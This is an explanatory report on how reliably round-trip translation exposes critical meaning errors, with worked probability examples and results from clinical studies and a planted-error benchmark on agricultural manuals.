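# How reliably round-trip translation detects meaning errors in high-stakes machine output

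## What a round-trip check is and who relies on it

Round-trip translation checks a translation by translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. Researchers use it to check questionnaires and grade translation software, and people who use online translators do it to find out whether a message makes sense before they send it. It is popular mostly because the person checking needs to know only one of the languages. People have disputed how far to trust it since before current translation software existed, and the answer matters most where a wrong translation can injure someone.

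In written discharge instructions, an emergency department doctor told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken with their kidney doctor. For *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of real discharge instructions, including this one, through Google Translate, and bilingual translators turned the output back into English. The Chinese version came back as "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor." The doctor had meant that the patient should stop taking it, as Kurtzman explains in a report on the study for the University of California. A doctor who knows no Chinese can see from the returned English that something has gone badly wrong.

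Translated back into English, the Spanish version was an instruction to "keep the medication for the kidney" until the appointment. The study's clinicians rated this error, too, as life-threatening, but it is easier to miss because "hold" and "keep" are similar in meaning in English. A tired reader who took them for synonyms would give the Spanish text to the patient.

### The four steps

The check on the kidney instruction consisted of a forward translation, a back-translation and a comparison. A doctor on a ward would then decide whether to use the translation. People who report that they "back-translated" a text may have done each of these steps quite differently.

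Forward translation takes the original into the language that the checker cannot read. The check is meant to assess this translation, which is the only one the patient will see. The translator can be a free online service, a chatbot or a person. A 2026 hospital study, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on free-form instructions for patients who read Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. Errors in the original can also carry over into an accurate translation. One clinician in the 2019 sample mistyped "low back strain" as "low back stain", and Google Translate correctly translated "stain" into both languages.

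Back-translation translates the output back into the original language. (Engineers also use the word for a way of making training data.) The simplest option is to use the same system in both directions. In an experiment with physicians, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used Google Translate from English to Chinese and back because ordinary users do the same. They suspect that translation websites encourage this habit by letting users reverse the direction with a single click. Another option is to use a separate system for the back-translation. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, trained a small language model on one farm machinery maker's operator manuals to translate 24 languages back into the English used in those manuals.

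A bilingual person can also do the back-translation, as in the kidney case. Either way, the check adds a second translation, with its own mistakes, to the one being tested. Khoong and colleagues therefore had another translator review every back-translation that the clinicians had judged inaccurate, in case the back-translation itself had introduced the error. A back-translator can also repair an error without noticing, but the review did not cover sentences whose back-translations looked right.

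A person or a program then compares the returned text with the original. In the 2019 study, two clinicians did this independently and a third settled their disagreements, all judging the content of each sentence, not its exact words. Older automatic scores, of which BLEU is the best known, count the words and short phrases that two texts share, so they penalize harmless paraphrases. To avoid this, *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) replaces BLEU with SBERT and BERTScore, which use a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. More recent work uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade a text. The prompt in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) calls for a score from 0 to 100 for preserved meaning, one of ten quality categories and a list of the issues found.

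The result also depends on what the returned text is compared with. The mistyped "stain" came back from Spanish as a "patch" on the back and from Chinese as a "spot". An LLM judge or an outside reader has only the text to compare, so either would find a fair match. The doctor who wrote the note would catch the mistake, remembering that the patient had strained a muscle.

After comparing the original with the back-translation, the checker decides what to do with the translation. Mehandru and colleagues asked their physicians whether they would give the Chinese sentence to a patient who reads only Chinese, and how confident they were on a scale of one to five. Outside an experiment, the checker can also reword the original and repeat the round trip, or call an interpreter. In Oksanen's proposal, an English-reading technical expert would go through the manual in every language and point out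 doubtful passages to the bilingual reviewers, whom the industry's standards already call for. If the comparison produces a score, someone has to choose a cutoff before the score can be used to make a decision, and the choice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### From Guam to the online translator

The method came out of cross-cultural research, where researchers wanted to ask people the same questions in different languages and often could not read the translations. Its usual reference is a 1970 article by Richard Brislin, based on his doctoral work at the University of Guam. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013), a thesis that argues against the method, describes the article in detail. An earlier researcher named Fink, working in Laos, could find nobody able to translate English directly into Lao, so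 he went through Thai in both directions and revised his English questions where the returned versions differed.

Brislin turned the idea into a procedure. One bilingual person translates the English text, and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Brislin wrote that identical English versions would "suggest" that the translation is equivalent to the original, but he listed reasons why this inference might fail. The two bilinguals might share a habit of pairing words that do not quite match, such as "amigo" and "friend". The back-translator might make sense of a poor translation. Or the forward translator might have kept English grammar, which is easy to turn back into English but useless for questioning people who speak only the other language.

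So Brislin tested the comparison against other evidence. He had 94 students translate and back-translate short essays, most of them between English and Pacific languages such as Chamorro and Palauan, and a reader who saw only the English marked every difference that might change the meaning. Bilingual raters then compared some of the translations directly with the originals. Brislin also checked whether people following translated instructions for assembling a paper picture made more mistakes than people who had the English instructions. For a questionnaire, he compared the answers of bilingual students who got the questions in English, in Chamorro or in a mixture of the two.

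People who borrow this procedure tend to leave out two of its features. Brislin rewrote the original English when a sentence would not translate into Chamorro. And when the returned text differed from the original, the researcher was supposed to discuss it with both bilinguals and find out why. Psychologists and health researchers still work roughly this way with questionnaires. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Back-translation* describes a process in which an independent linguist does the return translation, experts in the original country examine it, and the cycle repeats until the meanings converge.

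Some people have to write in a language they hardly know, with no bilingual colleague to ask and no other way to check the result. Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, call this task "outbound translation" and give everyday examples, such as explaining a computer fault to IT support or describing an administrative problem. They built a tool that shows the back-translation while the user types, and had Czech speakers use it to write questions in German. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, later studied the same kind of help for people writing from English into Czech and Estonian.

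The practice looks most worrying in hospitals, but the evidence on who does what there needs careful reading. For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (2022), Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi interviewed 20 physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives in the United States about patients whose language they do not share. The clinicians preferred professional interpreters, considered them necessary for discussing consent to surgery, and used Google Translate as a fallback. One family physician described using it on 6 a.m. rounds after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter. Nineteen of the 20 had used it to check particular medical words when they already knew some of the patient's language, which is much safer because they could judge the output themselves.

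Some of these clinicians did use back-translation, but they described asking a human interpreter to tell them in English what the interpreter had just told the patient. One obstetrician-gynecologist did this after every two or three sentences when a serious decision needed informed consent. Unlike a translation website, an interpreter can answer a follow-up question. In the 2023 physician experiment, Mehandru and colleagues cite these interviews when they call back-translation with the same system a common method among lay users, including physicians. The interviews are good evidence that clinicians want to hear their own words come back to them, but weaker evidence that they run machine round trips.

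Of the 65 physicians in the 2023 experiment, 17 percent reported using Google Translate about once a month when writing discharge instructions, and another 14 percent used it more often. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) draw on the same 20 interviews in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*. They observe that both users and researchers have relied heavily on back-translation to get around the language barrier, although it was unclear how reliable it is or when it helps.

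### What it means to catch an error

WMT, the machine translation conference, defines a critical error as a translation that departs from the meaning of the source in a misleading way and may have consequences for health, safety, law, money, religion or reputation. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's annotation guide, lists several, such as translating "wash your hands" as "shake hands" in a sentence about the coronavirus, moving a meeting from 8am to 8pm, and replacing "possibly" with "with certainty". Changing 0 Celsius to 32 Fahrenheit is not a critical error, because the two temperatures are equal.

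Specia presents these examples to English readers as back-translations, although the professional translators who annotated the output saw it in the target language. Every error in the guide is therefore visible in the English, which is useful for illustration, but a real back-translator should not be expected to preserve every error.

Any check for such errors can be judged by its detection rate, the share of real errors it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of correct translations it flags. Both are needed, because a check that flagged every sentence would catch every error but be useless. The same measures apply to the main alternative, quality estimation, in which software scores a translation from the source and the output without a human reference translation. Most quality estimation systems work directly from those two texts, though some researchers use a round-trip score instead.

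Much of the research on round trips instead aims to find out which of several translation systems is better on average. This system-level comparison tolerates a good deal of noise. Back-translation may make some sentences look worse than they are and others look better, but these effects can even out over thousands of sentences, provided it treats every system alike. The doctor is checking one sentence, so these errors can't average out. A method can rank systems well and still be a poor guide to whether this patient should receive this instruction.

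Better translation software widens the gap between the two questions. Deng and colleagues point out that people come to trust systems whose output is fluent and mostly right, and that developers may then see little need to warn anyone about the few remaining errors. A system can have an excellent average score and still mistranslate a doctor's instruction to stop a drug as an instruction to keep taking it. The same problem arises with Oksanen's manuals. An average score barely changes when a tightening torque of 85 Nm becomes 85 N, a service interval of 30 hours becomes 300, or "must" becomes "should", but the operator receives a different instruction from the one in the English manual.

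Users of the check hope that the text will come back intact. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* rests on the premise that, with a good system in each direction, meaning should survive the round trip. Users infer the converse, that if the meaning survived, the translation must be good. The premise does not support that conclusion, because a bad translation may also come back intact.

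The two rates give the question a precise form. Let *b* be the share of translations with a critical error before any check, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The chance that a translation is wrong even though nothing looked amiss is then

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 sentences, 20 contain a critical error, and the check raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the correct ones. If it detects 80 percent of the errors, 4 bad sentences remain among the 886 that pass, and the risk that a sentence contains a critical error falls from 1 in 50 before the check to about 1 in 220 among those that pass. If it detects 30 percent, 14 remain among 896, and the risk is still 1 in 64. If it detects only 10 percent, wrong translations pass as often as correct ones, so the risk stays at 1 in 50.

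## How a meaning error shows up or disappears on the way back

A round-trip check can catch a meaning error only if the back-translation leaves some trace of it in the returned English. Without that trace, even the most careful doctor or the best text-comparison program will miss the error.

### Five things that can happen

Oksanen planted errors in translated farm manuals, had a model translate the text back into English, and sorted the results into three groups. A carried error also appears in the back-translation, so a "must" that was mistranslated as "should" comes back as "should". A hidden error disappears because the back-translation restores "must". A garbled error comes back with a meaning that matches neither the error nor the original.

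Oksanen counts only carried errors as detected, because a reviewer cannot tell a corrupted sentence from an error. This rule is strict, since a doctor who gets nonsense back will probably not hand out the leaflet, and a garbled error may then do no harm. But a good translation can also come back as nonsense, and a checker who has seen that a few times may start to ignore nonsense. There are five cases, including the two possible outcomes for a correct translation.

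| Forward translation | What comes back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The original meaning | The translation rightly passes |
| Correct | Some other meaning | False alarm |
| Wrong | The same wrong meaning | Carried error |
| Wrong | The original meaning | Hidden error |
| Wrong | Neither | Garbled error |

*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives an example of a false alarm. Babelfish, a free translation website of the time, turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers considers quite acceptable, apart from a possible mistake in grammatical gender. Translated back into English, it became "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." The Italian word "selezioni" can be a polite instruction to select or the plural noun "selections". Babelfish chose the noun, so someone who knew no Italian, judging by the English, would have rejected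 a usable translation.

The same website translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat". A "melharuco" is a kind of bird, "tat" is not a Portuguese word, and the phrase means nothing. The site translated this back into English as "tit for tat".

Somers also offers examples in which the round trip seems to work, but one of them contains several problems. "Once, a jolly swagman camped beside a billabong" went into Russian and came back as "Once, the cheerful tramp has broken camp about a mouth of the river." The river mouth is a carried error, since the Russian also has a river mouth, while a billabong is a pool that a river has left behind. "Broken camp" is a false alarm. The Russian correctly uses an idiom for pitching camp whose verb literally means "to break", and only the English suggests that the tramp packed up and left. The Russian adjective and verb also have feminine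 endings, which make the swagman a woman, but this error is hidden because English has no such endings.

### Words left in English

The word "tat" survived the round trip because the system left it untranslated in the Portuguese phrase. A system that does not recognize a word may copy it into the output, so the English word is already there when the output is translated back.

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, compare two systems translating a sentence from English into German. One left "reclassified" and "Biotech" in English, and both words came back unchanged. The other translated "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which is good German, but it came back as "Biotechnology" and so didn't match the original. An automatic comparison of the English texts therefore scored the worse translation higher.

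Older systems could do something similar to a whole sentence. Somers explains that when they failed to analyze a sentence, they translated it word by word, choosing the most general equivalent each time, and that the return trip then produced much the same words. One of his examples originally states that the courts had "acquitted" a man and made something clear. After translation into German and back, part of it reads "the courts it released have has cleans made". About two thirds of the original's words came back, enough for a high score from a program that counts matching words. But the German also contains a real error, because it has the courts letting the man out of custody rather than acquitting him. The word "released" reveals this, but only to a reader who works through the nonsense around it.

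Copying is less of a danger than it was. Zhuo and colleagues found that a neural system, the kind now in general use, copied about half as often as an older system, and that most of the words it copied were names that are the same in both languages. Copying is also the easiest of these problems for a checker to catch, because a doctor who knows no Chinese can still see an English word in a Chinese sentence if they look at the Chinese.

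### Mistakes that undo each other

The other half of "tit for tat" returned for a different reason. Babelfish did translate "tit", but into the wrong word, "melharuco", which it then translated back to "tit". As long as a system links the two words in both directions, the English will come back intact whatever "melharuco" means to a Portuguese reader.

Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla (2024) point out in *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation* that a round trip is perfect whenever the second translation exactly reverses the first, even if neither translation is correct. For example, a forward system could shuffle the foreign vocabulary, always using the word for "left" to mean "right" and the word for "morning" to mean "evening". A back-translator that reversed the shuffle would return every sentence perfectly, but every foreign reader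 would get the wrong instruction.

They then produced such a system by inventing pairs of artificial languages with the same grammar but different vocabularies of 1,374 words each, and training a model to translate between them without ever showing it a sentence alongside its translation. The training rewarded the model for recovering the original sentence after a round trip. Round-trip BLEU scores were above 70 out of 100 in every run, but the translations never reached 7. The model gave almost every word a single translation, usually the wrong one, and used the same pairing on the way back.

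Ordinary translation software learns from millions of human translations, which makes a wholesale shuffle very unlikely. In the same experiment, adding just 1,000 correctly matched sentences raised the score for one pair of languages with identical grammar to 96. But the same argument applies to single words, and the ones at risk are those with few good examples in the training data, such as the name of a rare drug, an unusual machine part or a piece of local slang. Brislin had the same worry about his human translators. When a user reverses the direction on a translation website, the system can easily repeat its own pairings.

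### One foreign wording for two English meanings

An error can also hide when the foreign text is ambiguous. This problem also affects paraphrasing, where researchers often use round trips on the assumption that the returned sentence will keep the original meaning in different words. *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) examines which sentences a round trip in effect treats as equivalent.

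Let *e* be the original English sentence, *f* a foreign translation and *e′* the English that comes back. The probability of getting *e′* from *e* is a sum over all the foreign sentences that might lie in between:

P(e′ | e) = Σ P(f | e) × P(e′ | f)

Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a cause given its effect to the probability of the effect given its cause, turns this into

P(e′ | e) = P(e′) × Σ [P(f | e) × P(f | e′) / P(f)]

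The formula assumes that the system translating back is the exact statistical inverse of the one translating out, which is only roughly true of real software. P(e′) is how common the returned sentence is in English. The sum measures how much the likely translations of the two English sentences overlap, and a single shared translation can make it large.

Their example is the Spanish sentence "Irá a la escuela", which leaves out the pronoun, so the person going to school may be a man or a woman. A round trip may therefore turn "he" into "she", which would be a false alarm, since the Spanish was fine. If "he" comes back instead, the checker still doesn't know whether the Spanish reader can tell who is going. The ambiguity hardly matters for school, but it would matter in a note telling a couple which of them should stop taking a medicine.

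Ormazabal and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which two sentences are paraphrases only if they have all the same possible translations, with the same probabilities. "He will go to school" and "She will go to school" fail this test because only the first can become "Él irá a la escuela", with the masculine pronoun. The test fixes the definition of a paraphrase, and they built a paraphrasing system on a relaxed version of it. But it does little for the doctor, who has one translation and needs to know how a patient will understand it.

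The kidney instruction shows how ambiguous wording could injure someone. Suppose a system translates "hold the kidney medicine" with the Spanish verb "mantener", which can mean "keep", "maintain" or "hold". A Spanish-speaking patient would understand that they should continue the medicine, not pause it. If the back-translator chooses "hold", the doctor gets the original sentence back word for word. In the real case, a human translator wrote "keep", so the error was still visible, but barely.

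### Repair: when the likeliest original wins

When a foreign wording can have two English meanings, under the formula the more common English sentence has an advantage in the back-translation. This advantage is enough to hide errors even when the foreign text is not very ambiguous.

Take a manual in which the English has "must" and the translation wrongly has a word for "should". Suppose that a translator would choose this foreign wording with probability 0.9 if the English was "should" and 0.1 if it was "must". The wording is fairly clear evidence for "should". But suppose also that manuals of this kind have "must" in 95 percent of such sentences. For the back-translator, the probability that the original was "must" is then

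(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68

"Must" is the better bet, so "must" comes back and the error vanishes. If "must" and "should" were equally common, the same calculation would give

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10

and the back-translation would show "should". The foreign sentence is the same in both cases. Only the back-translator's expectations about English manuals have changed.

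With this wording, the error disappears abruptly once "must" accounts for more than 90 percent of such sentences. Oksanen set the back-translator to output the most likely word at each step, as developers commonly do when they want consistent translations, so a probability of 0.68 for "must" is enough to make every sentence of this kind come back with "must". The error is more likely to show when the foreign wording is less ambiguous. If the translator would use the wording for 99 in 100 "should" sentences and 1 in 100 "must" sentences, the probability of "must" falls to 0.16 even with the same strong bias toward "must", and the error shows.

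The arithmetic also suggests that wrong numbers should be the hardest errors to hide. A translator is very unlikely to turn "30 hours" into "300 hours", and general knowledge of English manuals gives little reason to prefer one number to the other. A back-translator given "300 hours" should therefore return "300 hours", even if the original was "30 hours". Oksanen found that wrong numbers did mostly stay visible, and that training the back-translator concealed weakened obligations more than any other error.

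For one of those obligations, the English manual has "Used oil must be collected and disposed of", and the altered Estonian version has a word meaning "should" instead of "must". The trained back-translator returned "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." A reader would notice the disposal company and might query it, but wouldn't see the planted error because the back-translation has "must" again.

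Oksanen attributes this to the training data. In 40 percent of the examples where the English had an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other language would not have had one, often because the translator had used a plain imperative or an infinitive. From such examples a model learns to use "must" in English instructions whatever the foreign text has. In terms of the calculation, the training raised the expectation of "must" and weakened the foreign wording as evidence against it. The training data also paired each English sentence with its versions in about 20 other languages, which can lead a model to memorize the English, although Oksanen tried to limit this by showing each sentence in only one language per pass through the data. Oksanen also kept whichever version of the model came closest to reproducing the English manuals, as an ordinary translation project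 would, and this selection favoured repair.

If the task is to work out what the English manual probably said, "must" is the right answer, and in the example above it would be right about two times in three. But the checker needs to know what the Estonian farmer will read.

This makes good round-trip results harder to interpret than they look. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) test language models by translating English sentences into 29 languages and back. They tried 133 new sentences in search of harder material and found that current models returned numbers, dates, idioms and the difference between words like "must" and "may" almost perfectly. They attribute this to progress, which must be a large part of the explanation, but a model that had become better at guessing the original would get the same scores. In *AskQE* (2025), GPT-4 could still identify nearly nine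 in ten planted critical errors after back-translation, which is separate evidence that good systems usually preserve errors when translating back.

Surrounding text can lead a back-translator to repair an error, just as general knowledge of manuals can. If the translation of a sedative leaflet drops the "not" from "Do not drive after taking this medicine", the foreign sentence read alone is an odd but clear statement that people may drive. After three paragraphs about drowsiness, it looks like a slip, and a back-translator with access to those paragraphs has good reason to put the "not" back. A conscientious human translator might do so without noticing. The extreme case is a chatbot that translates a text and then translates it back in the same conversation, because the original English is still available to it.

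### What the return trip cannot test

Unlike the errors discussed so far, some errors involve information that English cannot express, so even the most literal back-translation will not reliably reveal them.

Grammar is the clearest case. Another part of *M-GATE* uses sentences that linguists wrote with mistakes that depend on rules English does not have. In Finnish, "Thaimaaseen" is the wrong way to form "to Thailand" (it should be "Thaimaahan"), but both forms become "to Thailand" in English. In Khmer, a sentence about buying two sets of clothes uses a counting word that does not go with clothing. Burkert and colleagues point out that mistakes like these are invisible in an English gloss, so a translation could contain one in every line without any appearing in the back-translation.

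Errors in tone are no easier to detect. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, which defends the method, acknowledges that awkward phrasing, the wrong degree of formality and missing cultural nuance can all disappear in the back-translation. For example, if a German letter addresses an elderly patient with the familiar "du" instead of the polite "Sie", the error disappears because both become "you" in English. Even an excellent translator cannot preserve some features of the original. In their test, Burkert and colleagues left out deliberately ambiguous sentences, puns that depend on English words sounding alike, and sentences built to mislead the reader at first, because a translator has to choose one reading and lose the rest.

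Most of these faults would embarrass a hospital more than they would endanger anyone. The worrying ones involve distinctions that carry meaning in the other language but have no counterpart in English. Fijian, for example, has several words for "we", some of which exclude the person addressed. "Keitou", which appears in an example from *M-GATE*, means a few of us but not you. If a notice that "we" must leave the building used "keitou", it would exclude the reader, which is a serious mistranslation, but the back-translation would still have "we".

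### Choosing a back-translator that repairs less

The usual advice for catching more of these errors is to have a different system translate back, because it is less likely to share the first system's idiosyncratic pairings of words and phrases. A little evidence supports this. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) reports round trips of 10,000 sentences between Italian and Ladin, a small Romance language of northern Italy, using three models that the researchers had trained. Scores were lower when a different model translated back. That fits the idea that scores are inflated when a model translates its own output back, though the second model could also have lowered them by adding mistakes of its own. Translations from one of the three models came back well through all three, which is more reassuring than coming back well only through the model that produced them. Zhuo and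 colleagues also used several systems to check one another in translation competitions, and could identify entrants that relied heavily on copying.

A back-translator can restore the meaning it expects even when a different system wrote the translation. Oksanen's back-translator had not written the translations it was given, but it still restored "must". It did so because it had been trained on the same manufacturer's manuals. Before that training, the same model kept most of the weakened obligations weak. A company checking its translations should therefore be wary of the back-translator most familiar with its documents, even though that one will produce the most polished English.

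Telling the model to translate literally is the easiest measure, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports that when an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, stronger models told to translate faithfully often kept the awkwardness. That finding comes from reading examples by hand and concerns awkward phrasing, not plausible wrong words. Oksanen's prompt told the model not to "correct, complete or improve the content" both before and after its training on the manuals, but the model hid most of the weakened obligations only after training. So an instruction may help a capable general model stay literal, but it did not keep a model literal once it had learned a strong habit.

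The calculation with "must" and "should" is a reason to remove context. Burkert and colleagues send each foreign sentence back to the model as a separate request, so the model cannot consult the original. Every model in their benchmark works this way, so the scores don't measure how many errors this keeps from being hidden. Anyone using a chatbot can still easily take the same precaution by opening a new conversation. However, an isolated sentence is harder to translate. "Irá a la escuela" doesn't indicate whether "he" or "she" is right, and a back-translator that has to guess will sometimes make a correct translation look wrong.

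A checker could also ask for several back-translations and let the software vary its word choices instead of always taking the likeliest. In the worked example, "should" would then appear about one time in three, so five attempts would have about an 86 percent chance of showing it at least once. The checker would have to read all five, and some of the differences between them would mean nothing.

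## What planted errors reveal about the check

To count how often a back-translation hides an error, a researcher has to know where the errors are. Finding them in ordinary translations takes a lot of bilingual reading, because good systems make few critical errors and reviewers miss some of them. It is easier to plant errors in translations that should be correct, as Oksanen did with the farm manuals.

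That test, INVAR-Agri, contains 5,332 errors in 24 languages. The same small language model translated the altered texts back into English twice, once as released and once after training on the manufacturer's manuals.

### Building the test

The material came from 12 operator manuals by the Kverneland Group, which makes farm implements. Oksanen used ten for training and two, on rotary rakes and seed drills, for testing. Each test item pairs the original English with a translation that contains exactly one error. Some errors change a number or a unit. Others replace a word with its opposite, so that "Switch off the PTO shaft drive" (the shaft that carries power from the tractor to the implement) is translated as an instruction to switch it on. The rest weaken an obligation, remove a negation or drop a condition, as when the translation of "Lubricate all bearings after cleaning" leaves out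 "after cleaning".

Simple rules changed the numbers and units, and Gemma 4, a language model with 26 billion parameters, altered the wording in the other sentences. A second model, Clef, rejected any sentence that did not seem to contain the intended change. Oksanen checked 34 of the Finnish errors and found them all correct after some fixes to the rules. In 16 of the other languages, the only check came from another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which found 7 faulty items in a sample of 192.

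The filters were strict, and 26 of the 30 rejected Finnish sentences that Oksanen looked at contained valid errors. The filters also favoured short changes confined to one place, so the test has few of the errors a translator makes by misreading a whole clause.

A program with a record of every planted change searched the returned English for each error, looking for "300" where the manual has "30", or "should" where it has "must". An English-speaking reviewer has no such record and has to notice the difference unprompted. The detection rates therefore show how often errors were still visible in the returned English, and a reviewer could still overlook them.

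### Results before training

The back-translator was EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, an open model for European languages. It has 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Oksanen chose a model this small so that it would fit in the memory of a single machine. The table gives the share of planted errors still visible in the back-translation. Figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

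| Error type | Errors planted | Visible before training | Visible after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,094 | 97% | 93% |
| Unit | 383 | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word | 1,098 | 70% | 60% |
| Weakened obligation | 756 | 94% | 30% |
| Removed negation | 988 | 85% | 66% |
| Removed condition | 1,013 | 54% | 56% |
| All except conditions | 4,319 | 87% | 67% |

Before training, even this small model kept nearly every wrong number and unit, and 94 percent of the weakened obligations. Overall, it kept 87 percent of the planted errors and garbled another 8 percent, so 95 percent were visible if garbled errors count. It restored the original meaning, which hid the error, in only about 5 percent of cases.

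Among the error types that the program could measure, words replaced with their opposites had the lowest detection rate. This may be partly because the program looked for particular English words. If a back-translation had "start" where the record had "switch on", a reader would see the error but the program could miss it. Negation errors have a different problem, because in languages such as Czech and Slovenian a negative sentence often contains two negative words, and deleting one leaves the sentence negative. An accurate back-translation would then look as if it had hidden an error.

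The figures for removed conditions are not usable because the program relied on Clef to judge whether the condition was still there, and Clef was often wrong. Oksanen read 19 back-translations of these items and found the condition missing in all of them, but the automatic verdict agreed in only 42 percent. The true rate is probably far above 54 percent, although 19 items are too few to estimate it. Oksanen draws no conclusion from this error type, and the totals here leave it out.

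Those 19 items belonged to a larger check, which began with ten back-translations for each error type from each version of the model. Oksanen dropped three because the sentence with the error made no sense. For the other 117, Oksanen judged whether the back-translation matched the original English or the English with the error, without seeing which version had produced it. These judgments agreed with the program in 85 percent of cases, which is good enough to trust the large differences in the table but not the small ones. In seven cases the back-translation had changed the whole sentence so much that neither answer fitted. In practice a bilingual translator would have to look at those sentences, which is work the round trip is supposed to save.

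### Results after training

Oksanen then trained the model on 198,030 pairs of translated and English passages from the other ten manuals. Its COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9, an improvement by the usual standard. COMET scores a translation automatically, using a language model to compare it with its source and a reference translation. A company testing the two versions on its own manuals would have picked the trained one.

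But the trained version was much worse for checking translations. It kept only 67 percent of the errors visible, a drop of 20 points (95 percent interval 17 to 24). The share of weakened obligations that stayed visible fell from 94 to 30 percent. The trained model restored the original "must" in 62 percent of these sentences, up from 3 percent before training, and garbled another 8 percent. In the blind check, Oksanen saw the weakened obligation in all nine back-translations made before training and in none of the nine made after it.

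A model can also raise its COMET score by guessing the original, and the trained model seems to have reproduced some of it from memory. It returned the manual's English word for word in 21 percent of passages, up from 1.3 percent. On passages unlike anything in the training manuals, COMET rose only from 76.9 to 77.6, while the share that Clef judged to have the same meaning as the English fell from 80.5 to 67.8 percent.

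Manufacturers reuse text, so this overlap is normal. In the two test manuals, 69 and 42 percent of the passages also appear word for word in the training manuals. But copying does not explain all the losses. The share of weakened obligations that stayed visible fell to 26 percent in the copied passages and to 42 percent in the new ones, so many errors also disappeared in sentences the model had never seen. The losses appeared in all 24 languages and grew with more training. In a separate run that Oksanen let go on too long, 17 percent of the weakened obligations stayed visible.

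An automatic comparison could also have missed the damage. As an alternative to the program, Oksanen had Clef judge whether each back-translation meant the same as the English. Clef treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent. Measured by Clef's verdicts, training improved detection by 4 points.

These results come from one small model, one manufacturer and planted errors, not errors a translator made. Someone using a general online translator is closer to the untrained case. Their system is much stronger, though it has also learned more about what manuals usually contain.

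### How many wrong sentences get through

Oksanen's program flagged 24 percent of unaltered passages before training and 17 percent after it. Suppose that 5 percent of the translations contain an error, which is an assumption and not a measurement. For 10,000 sentences, the formula from the start of the report then gives:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences flagged | 435 | 335 |
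| Wrong sentences missed | 65 | 165 |
| Correct sentences flagged | 2,280 | 1,615 |
| Correct sentences passed | 7,220 | 7,885 |
| Share of passed sentences that are wrong | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 17% |

The check reduces the risk from 5 percent to 0.9 percent with the general model and to 2.0 percent with the trained one, but only about one in six alerts is real. The trained model flags fewer sentences, 1,950 instead of 2,715, but misses two and a half times as many errors. A reviewer who sees only the flagged sentences might well prefer the trained model because its list is shorter.

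The averages also don't show the worst case. If all 500 errors were weakened obligations, the trained model would miss 350, and 4.3 percent of the passed sentences would be wrong, which is hardly better than no check. The general model would miss 30, leaving 0.4 percent of the passed sentences wrong.

The assumed error rate matters just as much. If only 1 percent of the translations were wrong, then with the general model, 0.17 percent of those that passed would still be wrong, but only one alert in 28 would point to an actual error. As translation improves, a reviewer has to read more false alerts for every error found, and it would be hard to keep reading them carefully.

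The alert rates only approximate false alarm rates. Oksanen measured them on 2,016 unaltered passages from the manufacturer's published manuals, and some of those translations may really differ from the English, which would make some alerts correct. On the other hand, the program looked only for differences in numbers, units, obligations, negations and opposite words, and a human reader might query other things too.

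Oksanen also tried 432 edits that certainly preserve the meaning, such as replacing a decimal point with a decimal comma. The program flagged 26 percent of these before training and 32 percent after. With those rates in the calculation, 0.9 percent of the passed sentences are wrong before training and 2.5 percent after, so the conclusion hardly changes. But all of these edits concern how people write numbers and units, a small part of what a good translator changes.

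### A checker that reads both texts

Oksanen also trained the same small model to check translations without translating them back. This checker reads the English and the translation together and answers either "Same meaning." or "Check:" followed by a description of the difference. Its training data had 17,295 examples from the ten training manuals, about half with a planted error. A different language model planted these errors so that the checker could not succeed just by learning Gemma's habits.

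Without training, the checker flagged 22 percent of the errors and 19 percent of the unaltered passages, which is close to guessing. When the prompt included three worked examples, it flagged almost everything. After training, it flagged 90 percent of the errors and 3 percent of the unaltered passages. It caught 96 percent of the weakened obligations, the type of error that the trained back-translator hid most often.

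The checker was weaker on units, at 62 percent, and missed every torque whose unit had changed from "Nm" to "N". It caught between 4 and 55 percent of numbers that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. The training errors had doubled, halved or multiplied numbers by 1.5, and the checker seems to have learned to detect those changes better than to compare numbers in general. An ordinary program that compares the numbers and units in the two texts, without a language model, caught all of these number and unit errors. It flagged 0.8 percent of the unaltered passages, but also 38 percent of the harmless edits, because it did not recognize some ways of writing the same figure. Together the program and the checker found 97 percent of the errors other than removed conditions.

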